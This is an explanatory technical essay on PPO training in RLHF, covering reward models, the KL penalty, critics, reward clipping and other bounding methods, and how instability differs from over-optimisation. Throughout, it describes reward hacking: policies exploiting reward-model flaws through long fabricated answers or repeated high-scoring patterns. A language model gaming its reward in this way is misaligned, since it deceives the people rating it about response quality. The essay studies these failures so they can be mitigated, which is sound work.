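# Reward clipping and multi-epoch PPO in RLHF: training stability and over-optimisation of a learned reward

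## How PPO trains a language model against a learned reward, and two ways it fails

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model so that people prefer its responses. People compare pairs of responses, a separate model learns from these comparisons to give any response a numerical score, and a reinforcement learning algorithm then changes the language model so that its responses score higher. The best-known early versions of RLHF used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for this last step. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes RLHF as now one part of a longer process called post-training, alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer.

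Two PPO settings directly affect how a run uses the learned scores. Reward clipping replaces any score outside a chosen interval with the nearest end of that interval. The number of PPO epochs is the number of passes the algorithm makes over one batch of responses before it samples a new one. A run can fail in two ways, and knowing both helps in judging what either setting does. The optimisation can break down, or it can work well but raise a score that no longer tracks what people want.

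### From human comparisons to a reward model

RLHF starts from a language model that can already follow instructions. Developers usually produce one by supervised fine-tuning, which means taking a model that has learned to predict text and training it further on examples of good responses. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) ran PPO on a model that had skipped this step, and its command of language deteriorated severely. RLHF then uses two copies of the fine-tuned model. Training updates one copy, called the policy. The other, called the reference model, stays frozen so that developers can measure how far the policy has drifted from it.

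The reward model comes from human comparisons. Developers take a language model, remove the layer that predicts the next word, and put in its place a small layer that outputs one number for a prompt and response together. They then need a rule that connects these numbers to people's choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the gap between their scores:

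P(y_c preferred to y_r) = σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) )

Here x is the prompt, y_c the response the person chose, y_r the one the person rejected, and r the score. The sigmoid function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 about 95%. Training makes the choices that people actually made as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss, averaged over all the comparisons:

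loss = −log σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) )

The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change it. A score of 4 therefore has meaning only relative to other scores from the same reward model. This is awkward for any rule that compares scores with fixed limits, such as reward clipping.

Reward models also make mistakes, some of them systematic. Zheng and colleagues looked at the test pairs on which their reward models disagreed most with people. In one pair, the responses answered a question about who the gymnast Zou Kai is. The better response gave correct facts. The worse one was longer and contained a made-up biography, but the reward model scored it much higher. Training a policy on such scores encourages it to give long, confident answers that are made up.

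### The objective, and where the score enters

With a reward model in hand, developers set the policy the following goal, which PPO tries to maximise:

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

E is the average over prompts x and over responses y that the policy π samples. The KL divergence (KL for short) measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from that of the reference model π_ref. It is zero when both give every response the same probability, and it grows as the policy favours responses that are unlikely under the reference model. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence.

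According to Zheng and colleagues, the penalty is meant to keep the policy from settling too early on a single kind of response, and to keep its responses close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, where the reward model's scores are most trustworthy. The strength of the penalty varies widely in practice. Zheng and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.05, while Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, used 0.0001. The two values are not directly comparable, because the right coefficient depends on how widely a given reward model's scores are spread.

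A language model writes a response one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and PPO treats each token as an action that can earn its own reward. The reward for token t is

Rₜ = −β · log( π(yₜ | sₜ) / π_ref(yₜ | sₜ) )

where sₜ is the prompt plus the tokens written so far. The last token also receives the reward model's score, r(x, y). Over a whole response these rewards add up to the score minus β times the logarithm of a ratio: the probability the policy gives the response, divided by the probability the reference model gives it. The average of that logarithm over the policy's own responses is exactly the KL divergence, so the token rewards add up to the objective above. They arrive unevenly, though. A response of 300 tokens carries 300 KL terms, most of them small, and a single score at the end.

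### The critic, the advantage and ratio clipping

PPO trains another model, the critic, to predict from any point in a response how much reward is still to come. A token's advantage is the reward that followed minus the critic's prediction. If the critic predicted 1.0 and the remaining rewards came to 1.6, the advantage is 0.6, and training should make the token more likely. If the advantage is negative, training should make the token less likely. Making every token of a high-scoring response more likely would be simpler and works in principle, but it is very noisy, because some prompts lead to high scores whatever the policy writes, and a single score at the end gives little indication of which tokens contributed to it.

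In practice PPO computes the advantage by blending predictions with actual rewards, a technique called generalised advantage estimation. It starts from the one-step surprise

δₜ = Rₜ + γ V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

where V is the critic's prediction and γ a discount on later rewards, often set to 1 for language models. The advantage is then a weighted sum of the current surprise and all later ones:

Aₜ = δₜ + (γλ) δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)² δₜ₊₂ + …

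When λ is 0, the advantage relies on the critic's next prediction, which keeps noise low but carries over the critic's errors. When λ is 1, it relies on the rewards that followed, which removes most of that bias but increases noise. The critic learns by reducing the squared error between its predictions and the rewards that followed. Its accuracy affects training stability because a bad prediction produces a bad advantage, which moves the policy in the wrong direction.

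What remains is to turn advantages into an update. PPO compares the probability of each sampled token under the current policy with its probability under the version that sampled it, π_old:

ρₜ = π(yₜ | sₜ) / π_old(yₜ | sₜ)

It then maximises

J = E[ min( ρₜ Aₜ , clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aₜ ) ]

where "clip" holds the ratio between the two limits and ε is a small number such as 0.2. Suppose the policy gave a token a probability of 0.10 when it sampled it, and the advantage turned out positive. Updates push the probability up until it reaches 0.12. Past that point the objective is flat, and this token contributes nothing more. If the advantage was negative, the push ends at 0.08.

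The minimum in the formula makes the rule one-sided. If a token with a negative advantage has become more probable, rising to 0.13 for example, the objective is not flat there, and the update lowers its probability at full strength. Ratio clipping removes only the incentive to move a token's probability further in the direction it has already moved. The probability can still go past the limit, because all tokens share the same model parameters and updates for other tokens also change it. Ratio clipping is also different from reward clipping, which acts on scores rather than probabilities.

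### One iteration, step by step

A concrete set of numbers makes the order of events easier to follow. The PPO runs in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) collected 512 responses at a time and updated on 32 at a time, with two epochs. One iteration on those settings goes like this:

1. The policy samples 512 responses. These form the rollout batch, and the algorithm records the probability of every token at this moment as π_old.
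2. The reward model scores each complete response, and the reference model supplies the probabilities for the KL terms.
3. The critic predicts future reward at every token, and the algorithm computes the advantages.
4. The algorithm divides the rollout batch into 16 minibatches of 32 responses and takes one gradient step on each. These 16 steps make one PPO epoch.
5. It goes through the same 512 responses again for a second epoch, taking 16 more steps, and then discards them and returns to sampling.

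At the first of these 32 steps every ratio equals 1, because the policy is still the one that produced the responses, and ratio clipping has no effect. From the second step on, the responses are off-policy data: an earlier version of the policy wrote them. The number of steps per rollout batch differs widely between projects. Zheng and colleagues sampled 128 responses and updated on 32, which gives four steps per epoch, and Lambert puts common practice at one to four gradient steps per batch. (In supervised fine-tuning, "epoch" means a pass over the whole training dataset. A PPO epoch covers a single rollout batch.)

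In step 2, reward clipping replaces any score outside a chosen interval with the nearest limit, so the advantages no longer reflect how far outside the interval the score was. In step 5, multi-epoch training repeats the updates on the same responses, so the policy can move further from the version that generated them before new responses are sampled.

### Over-optimisation and the gold-reward experiments

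PPO raises the proxy reward, which is the reward model's score, because that is the only signal available for every response. Developers, however, want a policy whose responses people prefer. Over-optimisation occurs when the proxy reward keeps rising while human preference for the policy's responses falls. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

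Finding the point at which this happens would take an enormous number of human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with a model. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores, the gold reward, as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They held back a tenth of the labels for testing and trained smaller proxy reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then used PPO to train a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against a proxy. During this training, they used the gold reward only to check whether the policy was really improving.

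The proxy reward model is deliberately smaller than the gold model. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that human preferences are too complex for a network of limited capacity to capture, and that using a small proxy for a large gold model reproduces this limitation.

In the PPO runs the gold reward first rose and then fell, while the proxy reward continued to climb. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, Gao and colleagues fitted the curve

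gold reward = d (α − β log d)

They shifted the scores so that the initial policy averaged zero. The constants α and β are fitted to the data, and this β is not the KL coefficient in the objective. On this curve, the gold reward peaks where log d = α/β − 1. It returns to zero, where the policy would have lost everything it had gained, when d is e (about 2.7) times as large. Because d is the square root of the KL, that point is at about 7.4 times the KL at the peak.

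Larger proxy reward models had nearly the same α but a smaller β, so their peaks came later and were higher. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall after the peak mainly to the reward model scoring answers unlike those it was trained on. They give the example of length. If longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, and the policy will eventually produce answers so long that this is false. They had seen policies do this in other experiments.

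The exact shape of the curve is less certain than its rise and fall. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after trying several, and they note that it cannot hold near the start, where its slope is infinite. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the formula to methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold reward. In that setting, the formula had half the error of a quadratic in KL, but about the same error as a quadratic in d. Gao and colleagues also ran PPO mostly at its default settings and warned that other settings might give different trends, so how reward clipping or extra epochs would affect the curve remains open.

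They switched off the KL penalty in most runs. When they turned it on, the gold reward at any given KL did not measurably improve. The penalty made the policy stop earlier on the same curve, much as ending the run sooner would have, though they suspected this result was sensitive to other settings.

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the exercise with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. It found that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of whichever is smaller, the KL budget or the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Collecting more data is therefore of limited help, since ten times as many comparisons add only a fixed amount to the KL that the reward model can support. The tests did not use PPO; one of the methods was best-of-n sampling, which draws several responses and keeps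 the one with the highest score. Wolf and colleagues studied PPO with new comparisons collected and the reward model retrained between rounds. They found that over-optimisation tended to shrink from round to round, but that the gains diminished after three rounds and some over-optimisation remained after four.

Gao and colleagues point out a limitation that all of these experiments share. Comparing a proxy with a gold reward model shows where the proxy departs from the labels it was trained on, but not where those labels depart from what people want. The method therefore leaves out one source of over-optimisation in practice.

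### Telling over-optimisation from instability

Instability is a failure of the optimisation itself. Losses diverge, updates become erratic, or the proxy reward collapses. In over-optimisation, by contrast, PPO succeeds in training a policy that earns a very high proxy reward.

A run by Zheng and colleagues shows that over-optimisation can look like successful training when only the reward and the losses are monitored. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a plain version of PPO. The training losses converged smoothly and the reward went up, but when people and GPT-4 compared the responses with those of the supervised model, the higher reward did not correspond to better behaviour. The policy had settled into fixed patterns that the reward model scored unusually high.

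The failure was visible in three other measurements: the KL divergence from the reference model changed markedly, responses grew longer, and perplexity (a measure of how uncertain the model is about its next token) fell as the policy repeated its favoured patterns. Zheng and colleagues recommend monitoring these three because they take little compute, while a win rate (the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the policy's response to a baseline's) requires a person or a strong model to read the responses. Only the win rate measures the failure directly, because a policy can also move far from the reference model or write longer responses when it has improved.

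The runs in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* failed in the other way. The 3-billion-parameter model would suddenly refuse to answer or stop mid-sentence. Average response length fell, the reward dropped sharply, and the run did not recover. The critic's loss increased significantly before the collapse or at the same time. Raising or lowering the critic's learning rate did not help significantly. Restarting from three iterations earlier with a fresh critic led to a much higher reward, but training still collapsed easily after another 10 to 20 iterations.

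That timing suggests the critic may be the cause but doesn't prove it, since a policy that starts producing broken text will also disrupt the critic's predictions. Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *EasyPPO*, where they changed how the critic learns and kept the standard policy update. Plain PPO and the other variants they tested each collapsed in at least one of three settings (coding, mathematics and search), while the version with the modified critic stayed stable in all three. They also repeated the coding runs with three different starting points for the critic. None of the runs with the modified critic collapsed, while two of the three runs with the strongest alternative did.

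These experiments also show that PPO can become unstable without a learned reward to over-optimise or repeated epochs. The rewards came from automatic checks of the task, not from a reward model trained on human preferences, and the policy took only one update on each rollout batch. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) describes a similar breakdown on tasks that require long chains of reasoning, where output length and validation performance both fell soon after training began.

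The signals compare as follows.

| Signal | Over-optimisation | Instability |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | Keeps rising | Drops suddenly, sometimes repeatedly |
| Win rate or gold reward | Stalls or falls while the proxy reward rises | Falls along with the proxy reward |
| Critic loss | Can converge smoothly | Can jump before the collapse or during it |
| Response length | Often grows | Often shrinks, with unfinished sentences |
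| KL from the reference model | Climbs as the policy drifts | Not specific; an erratic update can make it jump |
| Perplexity | Falls as responses become uniform | Not specific; can rise if the text breaks down |

Zhou and colleagues also track the size of the critic's gradients and its explained variance, which is the share of the variation in rewards that its predictions account for. In their coding runs, the explained variance swung sharply under the less stable methods and rose steadily under the modified one.

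Papers do not always distinguish the two failures. Zheng and colleagues discuss their smooth but over-optimised run as a case of instability, and by "stable" PPO they partly mean that the policy has not drifted into high-scoring patterns. This explains an apparent conflict over the KL penalty. Zheng and colleagues found it critical for long, stable training, while Gao and colleagues found that it did not measurably improve gold reward at a given KL. Both can be right, because a penalty that keeps the policy near the reference model will suppress the symptoms Zheng and colleagues were watching without making the reward model more accurate.

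Training collapse can also hide over-optimisation. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, lowering the KL coefficient from 0.3 to 0.05 led to a higher final reward, as theory predicts, but below 0.05 the model collapsed before it reached the highest possible reward. A run that collapses this early may never reach the peak of the gold-reward curve. If a change to PPO prevents the collapse, the policy can move past that peak, and over-optimisation may then appear.

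## What reward clipping is, and which other operations it is confused with

Reward clipping acts on a single number, the score that the reward model gives a complete response, before PPO computes anything else from it. With limits at −c and c, any score outside them moves to the nearer one:

clip(r, −c, c) = max( −c, min(r, c) )

PPO code also clips at least four other quantities, and developers can bound a score in several other ways. Evidence about one of these operations often does not apply to another.

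### From Atari games to reward models

Reward clipping comes from work on video games. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained deep Q-networks (DQN) to play seven Atari games from screen pixels. They wanted to use the same settings for every game, but games award points on very different scales. Across the wider Atari collection, high scores range from 10 in Surround to 89 million in Video Pinball, according to *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023). A DQN learns by correcting errors in its predictions of future reward, so larger rewards cause larger errors and larger updates. A learning rate that suits one game can therefore be far too high for another. Mnih and colleagues counted every positive reward as 1 and every negative reward as −1 during training, which let them use one learning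 rate for all seven games.

This rule keeps only the sign of the reward. Atari points are whole numbers, so clipping to the interval from −1 to 1 gives the same result, and later papers usually describe the rule as clipping. The two rules differ on reward-model scores, which can be fractional. Clipping leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged, while the sign rule changes it to 1.

Mnih and colleagues acknowledged that clipping prevented their agent from distinguishing large rewards from small ones. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) points out that such an agent learns to maximise the frequency of rewards rather than their sum. This often did little harm, since collecting many rewards of any size is a good strategy in many Atari games, as *Return-based Scaling* (2021) notes. The Atari experiments in *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) still train on rewards of −1, 0 and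 1, but report the raw game scores.

Clipping has a different effect and purpose in RLHF than in Atari games. An Atari agent receives many rewards per game, so it can still learn from how many it gets when clipping hides their size. A language model receives only one score per response, so clipping a score that is past the limit hides how good the reward model judged the response to be. RLHF developers clip partly to protect the critic from extreme values and partly to limit what the policy can gain from the reward model's mistakes. An unusually high score may be such a mistake, whereas points in a game are the true objective.

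### Other ways to bound a score

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compared many of these methods in PPO. ("Reward hacking" is their term for exploiting flaws in the reward model, which leads to over-optimisation.) The simplest is a one-sided ceiling:

min(r, c)

This limits how much a response can gain from a high score but leaves low scores at full size.

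Another method first puts the scores on a standard scale and then clips them. Zheng and colleagues used

clip( (r − μ) / s , −δ, δ )

where μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of past scores. The limit δ is therefore a number of standard deviations. Zheng and colleagues credit this method to Mnih's group, although the Atari rule had no normalising step.

Fu and colleagues used a close relative, which they call simply "Clip":

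clip( r, μ − s, μ + s )

Here μ and s are running values updated during training. Subtracting μ from the result and dividing by s gives the previous formula with δ = 1. Unlike that formula, this one leaves the scores in their original units.

Min-max scaling uses the lowest and highest scores seen so far:

(r − r_min) / (r_max − r_min)

The result lies between 0 and 1. This method bounds the reward without flattening anything, because every score moves by the same linear rule.

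Reward squashing replaces the hard limits with a smooth curve. Fu and colleagues recommend a version based on the sigmoid:

σ( r − r_ref )

where r_ref is the score of a response that the reference model wrote to the same prompt. By default they average the result over ten such responses. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this quantity is the probability that a person would prefer the policy's response to the reference response, as the reward model estimates it. They also tested the logarithm of a sigmoid, which approaches zero for high scores but has no lower bound, so it works like a smooth ceiling.

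### Fixed and moving intervals

When the clipping interval is fixed, more responses reach its upper limit as training raises the policy's scores, and those responses all get the same clipped score.

A moving interval shifts as the policy's recent scores change. Suppose recent scores average 1 with a standard deviation of 2. Fu and colleagues' "Clip" then uses the interval from −1 to 3, and a score of 8 counts as 3. If the average later climbs to 8 with the same spread, the interval runs from 6 to 10, and a score of 8 passes through unchanged. The rule limits how far a response's score can differ from other recent scores, but not how high scores can climb over a whole run. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, the proxy reward kept climbing under this rule while the win rate fell.

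How closely the clipping interval follows the policy depends on how many past scores the code keeps. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) standardised each score using the previous 1,000. Each PPO step used 64 responses, so those 1,000 scores were replaced about every 16 steps. An average over the whole run would lag behind an improving policy, and new scores would reach the upper limit more often.

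### A worked example

Suppose five responses score −7, −1, 0.5, 3 and 12. Their mean is 1.5 and their standard deviation is about 6.2. In the table, these five scores are the whole history, and the reference score for the sigmoid is 0.

| Method | −7 | −1 | 0.5 | 3 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip at ±5 | −5 | −1 | 0.5 | 3 | 5 |
| Ceiling at 5 | −7 | −1 | 0.5 | 3 | 5 |
| Normalise, then clip at ±1 | −1 | −0.40 | −0.16 | 0.24 | 1 |
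| Normalise, then clip at ±0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.16 | 0.24 | 0.3 |
| Min-max scaling | 0 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 1 |
| Sigmoid | 0.001 | 0.27 | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.99999 |

Clipping at ±5 leaves the three middle scores unchanged but reduces the best response's lead over the next best from 9 points to 2. All five responses still have different rewards, but a sixth response with a score of 6 would get the same reward as the one that scored 12.

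After normalising, the same limit of 5 would change nothing, because even the score of 12 is only 1.7 standard deviations above the mean. A limit of 0.3, one of the values Zheng and colleagues tried, makes the responses that scored −7 and −1 tie, although they were 6 points apart. It also leaves a gap of 0.40 between the responses that scored 0.5 and 3, but only 0.06 between those that scored 3 and 12.

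The sigmoid keeps all five scores in order but changes the relative sizes of the gaps between them. The largest remaining gap, 0.35, is between −1 and 0.5, which were only 1.5 points apart. The 9-point gap between 3 and 12 shrinks to less than 0.05. Min-max scaling keeps every gap in proportion, so the response that scored 12 stands out as much as before, but one extreme score squeezes all the others together.

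### Why the limit has no natural units

The effect of a limit of 5 depends on the reward model, because training on comparisons does not determine the offset of its scores, and reward models also differ in how widely their scores are spread.

In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) give figures that show how much this matters. They trained reward models of three sizes on the same comparisons of summaries, using four random seeds for each size. The table gives averages over the seeds on validation data.

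| Reward model | Mean score | Standard deviation | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 2.1 | 1.7 | 8.3 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | 0.9 | 1.4 | 6.0 |
| 6.9 billion parameters | 4.8 | 1.9 | 11.8 |

A limit of 5 would almost never apply to the middle model, where it is three standard deviations above the mean, but it could affect nearly half of the largest model's responses because it is barely above that model's mean. The mean score depends on the seed as well as the model's size. For the 2.8-billion-parameter model, it varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 2.4, which is more than the typical spread of scores within one model.

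Developers can remove the offset by adding a constant to every score. Huang and colleagues, following earlier work at OpenAI, chose the constant so that human-written reference summaries score zero on average. A limit of 5 then means five points above the average reference summary, though the spread of scores can still differ between models. The centred sigmoid subtracts the reference score, which cancels any constant added to all scores. Without centring, if a reward model's scores were all near 10, the sigmoid would give nearly every response a reward of about 1.

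The same problem affects other fixed numbers that code mixes with scores. Huang and colleagues meant to penalise any response that did not end properly by giving it a reward of −1. But on one of their example posts, a properly finished summary from the supervised model scored −3.4, so on that scale an unfinished response would have received a higher reward.

### Clipping before the KL penalty

PPO's reward also includes the KL penalty, so it matters whether the score is clipped before or after the penalty is added. Zheng and colleagues normalise and clip the score, then add the penalty. Fu and colleagues also bound the score before adding the penalty. In code from Microsoft's DeepSpeed-Chat, which the GitHub user CZH-THU quoted in a bug report, the function clips the score to a symmetric interval and then adds it to the last token's KL term.

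In this order, clipping bounds the score but not the penalty. For example, a response might have a score of 12 and a KL penalty of 4.25, which would be the average penalty in one of Huang and colleagues' over-optimised runs (a KL of about 85 with a coefficient of 0.05). Clipping the score at 5 first gives a total of 0.75. Clipping the total instead would reduce 12 − 4.25 = 7.75 to 5, and the penalty would have no effect on this response.

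A ceiling on the reward can also cancel other adjustments made before it is applied. Fu and colleagues subtract 0.01 from the score for every token beyond 300 before bounding it. With a ceiling of 5, a 500-token response that scores 12 would drop to 10 and then to 5, the same reward as a short response with the same score.

Changing the scale of the score also changes the relative strength of the KL penalty. In the worked example, normalising divides score differences by 6.2, so the same KL coefficient gives a penalty 6.2 times as strong relative to those differences. The sigmoid also shrinks score differences. Even at its centre, where it is steepest, one extra point of score adds only about 0.25 to the reward. An experiment that compares bounding methods at a single KL coefficient therefore also compares different penalty strengths.

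### What else PPO clips

The table lists the other quantities that PPO code commonly clips, in the order in which they come up during an iteration.

| Operation | What it limits | When it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Reward clipping | The score of a complete response | After scoring, before the KL penalty |
| Advantage clipping | The advantage of each token | After the critic's predictions |
| Ratio clipping | The incentive to keep changing a token's probability | In the policy's loss, at every gradient step |
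| Value-loss clipping | The incentive to keep changing the critic's prediction | In the critic's loss, at every gradient step |
| Gradient clipping | The overall size of the gradient | Just before each change to the parameters |

Advantage clipping is the easiest to mistake for reward clipping, because both keep extreme values out of the update. But an advantage measures how much better or worse a response did than the critic expected. If a response scores 12 and the critic expected 11.5, the advantage is small and advantage clipping doesn't change it, while reward clipping at 5 would reduce the score to 5. Zheng and colleagues recommend constraining the reward, and they advise against combining changes to rewards, advantages and the critic's loss, because some of these changes interfered with each other.

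Value-loss clipping treats the critic much as ratio clipping treats the policy. Fu and colleagues write the loss for one prediction as

max( (V − G)² , (clip(V, V_old − δ, V_old + δ) − G)² )

where V is the critic's current prediction, V_old its prediction when the response was sampled, and G the reward that followed. Suppose V_old is 1, G is 2 and δ is 0.2. Once V rises past 1.2, the second term is the larger one and no longer changes with V, so this token stops pushing the prediction up. The limit is in units of reward, so its effect also depends on the scale of the scores. Ratio clipping doesn't have this problem, because a ratio of probabilities has no units.

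Gradient clipping shrinks the whole gradient when its length exceeds a threshold, without changing its direction. Fu and colleagues set this threshold to 5 for both the policy and the critic. The threshold is unrelated to their reward ceiling, which is also 5.

Normalising is often combined with clipping, but it rescales rewards instead of capping them. Huang and colleagues describe an optional step called reward whitening, which divides rewards by their standard deviation, so an extreme reward is still extreme relative to the others.

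### Defaults in RLHF libraries

The names of settings add to the confusion. In TRL, Hugging Face's training library, `cliprange` sets the limit for clipping the ratio, not the reward. The *TRL documentation* gives it as 0.2. In verl, another open-source library, `clip_ratio_c` also applies to the ratio. It limits how strongly an update lowers the probability of a token that has a negative advantage but has become much more probable. Ordinary ratio clipping sets no limit in this case. The verl documentation gives the default as 3.0.

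Reward clipping is often optional. An older version of TRL had a separate setting for it, `score_clip`, which defaults to `None` (no clipping) in Hugging Face's *ppo_config.py*. Score scaling, score normalisation and reward whitening are also off by default. PyTorch's *RewardClipping*, a general reinforcement learning component, takes separate lower and upper limits and sets neither by default. The DeepSpeed-Chat function, by contrast, clips every score it receives. Two teams could therefore both report standard PPO with a clip range of 0.2 when only one of them had clipped the reward.

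## Why bounded rewards can steady training

The usual argument for bounding rewards concerns the critic. Fu and colleagues suggest that very high scores make it harder for the critic to learn, and that its errors then spread to the policy. The argument has four steps:

1. Reward models occasionally give extreme scores.
2. The critic learns by reducing squared error, so one extreme score can dominate its loss.
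3. The critic's predictions get worse, which makes the advantages noisy.
4. Noisy advantages cause large, erratic updates to the policy.

If all of this holds, limiting the scores removes the cause of the problem. The effect on squared error follows from arithmetic, but whether the rest holds depends on the reward model and the other parts of the PPO code.

### One score of 50 in a batch of 64

In a simplified example with no KL penalty and one step per response, a reward model scores 64 responses. It gives 21 of them 0.5, 21 of them 1, 21 of them 1.5, and the last one 50. The critic has learned to predict 1 for every response. Its squared error on the last response is 49² = 2,401, while its squared errors on the other 63 total 10.5.

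| | Without the extreme score | With the score of 50 | With 50 clipped to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average squared error | 0.17 | 37.7 | 0.41 |
| Extreme score's share of the loss | – | 99.6% | 60% |
| Average gradient | 0 | −1.53 | −0.125 |
| Best single prediction | 1 | 1.77 | 1.06 |

The gradient for each response is twice the critic's error, and when the average gradient is negative, training raises the critic's predictions. Clipping rewards at 5 reduces the average gradient to about a twelfth of its size. The clipped response still accounts for 60% of the loss, because 5 is also far from the other scores.

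The last row gives the prediction that would minimise the loss if the critic had to predict the same value for every response. A real critic can tell prompts apart, but all its predictions depend on the same parameters, so a large error on one response also shifts its predictions for others. If the prediction is 1.77, all 63 ordinary responses score below the prediction, and PPO would make even those that scored 1.5 less likely, whereas a prediction of 1.06 gives the responses that scored 1.5 an advantage of 0.44.

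Zhou and colleagues derive a more general version of this effect. For the critic's final layer, the average squared size of the gradient from a prompt is proportional to

(V − E[R])² + Var(R)

where V is the critic's prediction, E[R] the average reward for that prompt and Var(R) the variance of its rewards. The first term shrinks as the critic improves, but the second doesn't. With unlimited data this noise would average out and leave the best prediction unchanged. In a finite batch, the prompts with the most variable rewards can dominate the update.

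To test this, Zhou and colleagues measured the critic's gradients on 512 responses at each of three points in a coding run. Prompts with more variable rewards tended to produce larger gradients, and the pattern was stronger later in training. The rewards in this run were already between 0 and 1, so bounding rewards doesn't remove the imbalance. They instead divide each prompt's critic loss by the standard deviation of its rewards, without changing the rewards themselves. When they split each rollout batch into four minibatches for the critic, training collapsed without this weighting but kept its gains with it.

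Replacing the squared error may not be enough either. HL-Gauss PPO does so by training the critic to classify rewards into 101 ranges, and it was one of the methods that collapsed in their comparison.

### How often extreme scores occur

A score of 50 among scores near 1 would be very unusual. In the validation data from Huang and colleagues, the highest score was about 3.7 standard deviations above the mean for each size of reward model. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso measured the tails of reward models in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) and found them consistent with light-tailed errors, in which very large errors are extremely rare. They warn that future sources of reward could have heavier tails.

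Extreme scores are more likely when responses differ from the reward model's training data. For example, Lambert notes that responses cut off by the length limit can receive unpredictable scores. He recommends scoring only responses that end properly and giving the others a fixed penalty. This removes one source of extreme scores without clipping rewards.

Over-optimisation can also produce extreme scores. Zheng and colleagues plotted the distribution of scores at different stages of a PPO run. It stayed the same while training was stable, and developed a long tail only after the policy had settled into fixed patterns. In that run, the extreme scores look more like a result of the failure than its cause.

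Scores can also vary widely because prompts differ. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (Kutalev and Markoff, 2024) points out that reward models learn only to rank responses to the same prompt. A mediocre answer to one prompt can therefore score far higher than an excellent answer to another. A critic can learn such differences because it sees the prompt, but a fixed clipping interval clips all the responses to a high-scoring prompt as if they were extreme.

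### From the critic's errors to the policy

The effect of the critic's errors on the policy depends on λ, the setting that blends predictions with actual rewards. When λ is 1, a bad prediction adds noise to the policy update but doesn't bias it on average. When λ is lower, a bad prediction can also bias the update.

*Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) tested training stability with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 maths problems that it could already solve. The reward was 1 or 0, and a sound training method should have brought the average close to 1. Standard PPO collapsed even with λ at 1. A variant that limits the absolute change in a token's probability, instead of the ratio of new to old probability, was stable with λ at 1 but unstable at 0.99.

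In the unstable runs, the critic predicted values outside the range from 0 to 1, although no response could earn such a reward. Bounded rewards were therefore not enough on their own to keep training stable. Training became stable when Qi and colleagues used a smooth curve to keep the critic's predictions inside the range. This fix requires a known range. In RLHF, a clip or sigmoid could bound the score, but not the KL penalties that PPO adds to it.

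### Other limits on the size of an update

Even very noisy advantages don't necessarily cause large updates, because PPO code usually has other safeguards. One is advantage normalisation, which subtracts the batch mean from each advantage and divides by the batch standard deviation. In a batch of 64, no normalised advantage can exceed √63, or about 7.9, however extreme the original value.

This limits the size of the update but not the extreme score's influence on the other responses. In the example above, the score of 50 raises the standard deviation of the advantages to 6.1, so after normalisation the gap between a response that scored 0.5 and one that scored 1.5 is only 0.16. Clipping the score of 50 to 5 first makes that gap 1.56, which preserves much more of the difference between ordinary responses.

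Normalising the scores themselves has a similar weakness. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025) reports that most open-source PPO code for RLHF normalises the scores first. This rescales the scores without capping them, so the extreme one would still account for nearly all of the critic's loss.

Kutalev and Markoff found that PPO often diverged suddenly when they normalised the scores with a moving average and standard deviation. Normalising the advantages in each batch worked much better and kept the size of the gradient roughly constant. But the gradient stayed that large even after the scores had stopped improving, when it was mostly noise, and the model gradually got worse. They recommend stopping early or lowering the learning rate at that point.

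Qi and colleagues observed the same problem and removed advantage normalisation. In their small maths test, this gave similar training rewards and better results on held-out problems, but the benefit on a larger dataset was modest. *REINFORCE++* (2025), however, normalises across the whole batch and attributes a large improvement in stability to doing so. Its method has no critic, so the two results don't directly conflict.

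Gradient clipping also limits the size of an update, but it shrinks the contributions of ordinary responses along with the extreme one. Zhou and colleagues calculated how much damage a single response can still do. If the code splits a rollout batch into M minibatches and clips each gradient at length c, changing one response can move the average clipped gradient by at most

2c / M

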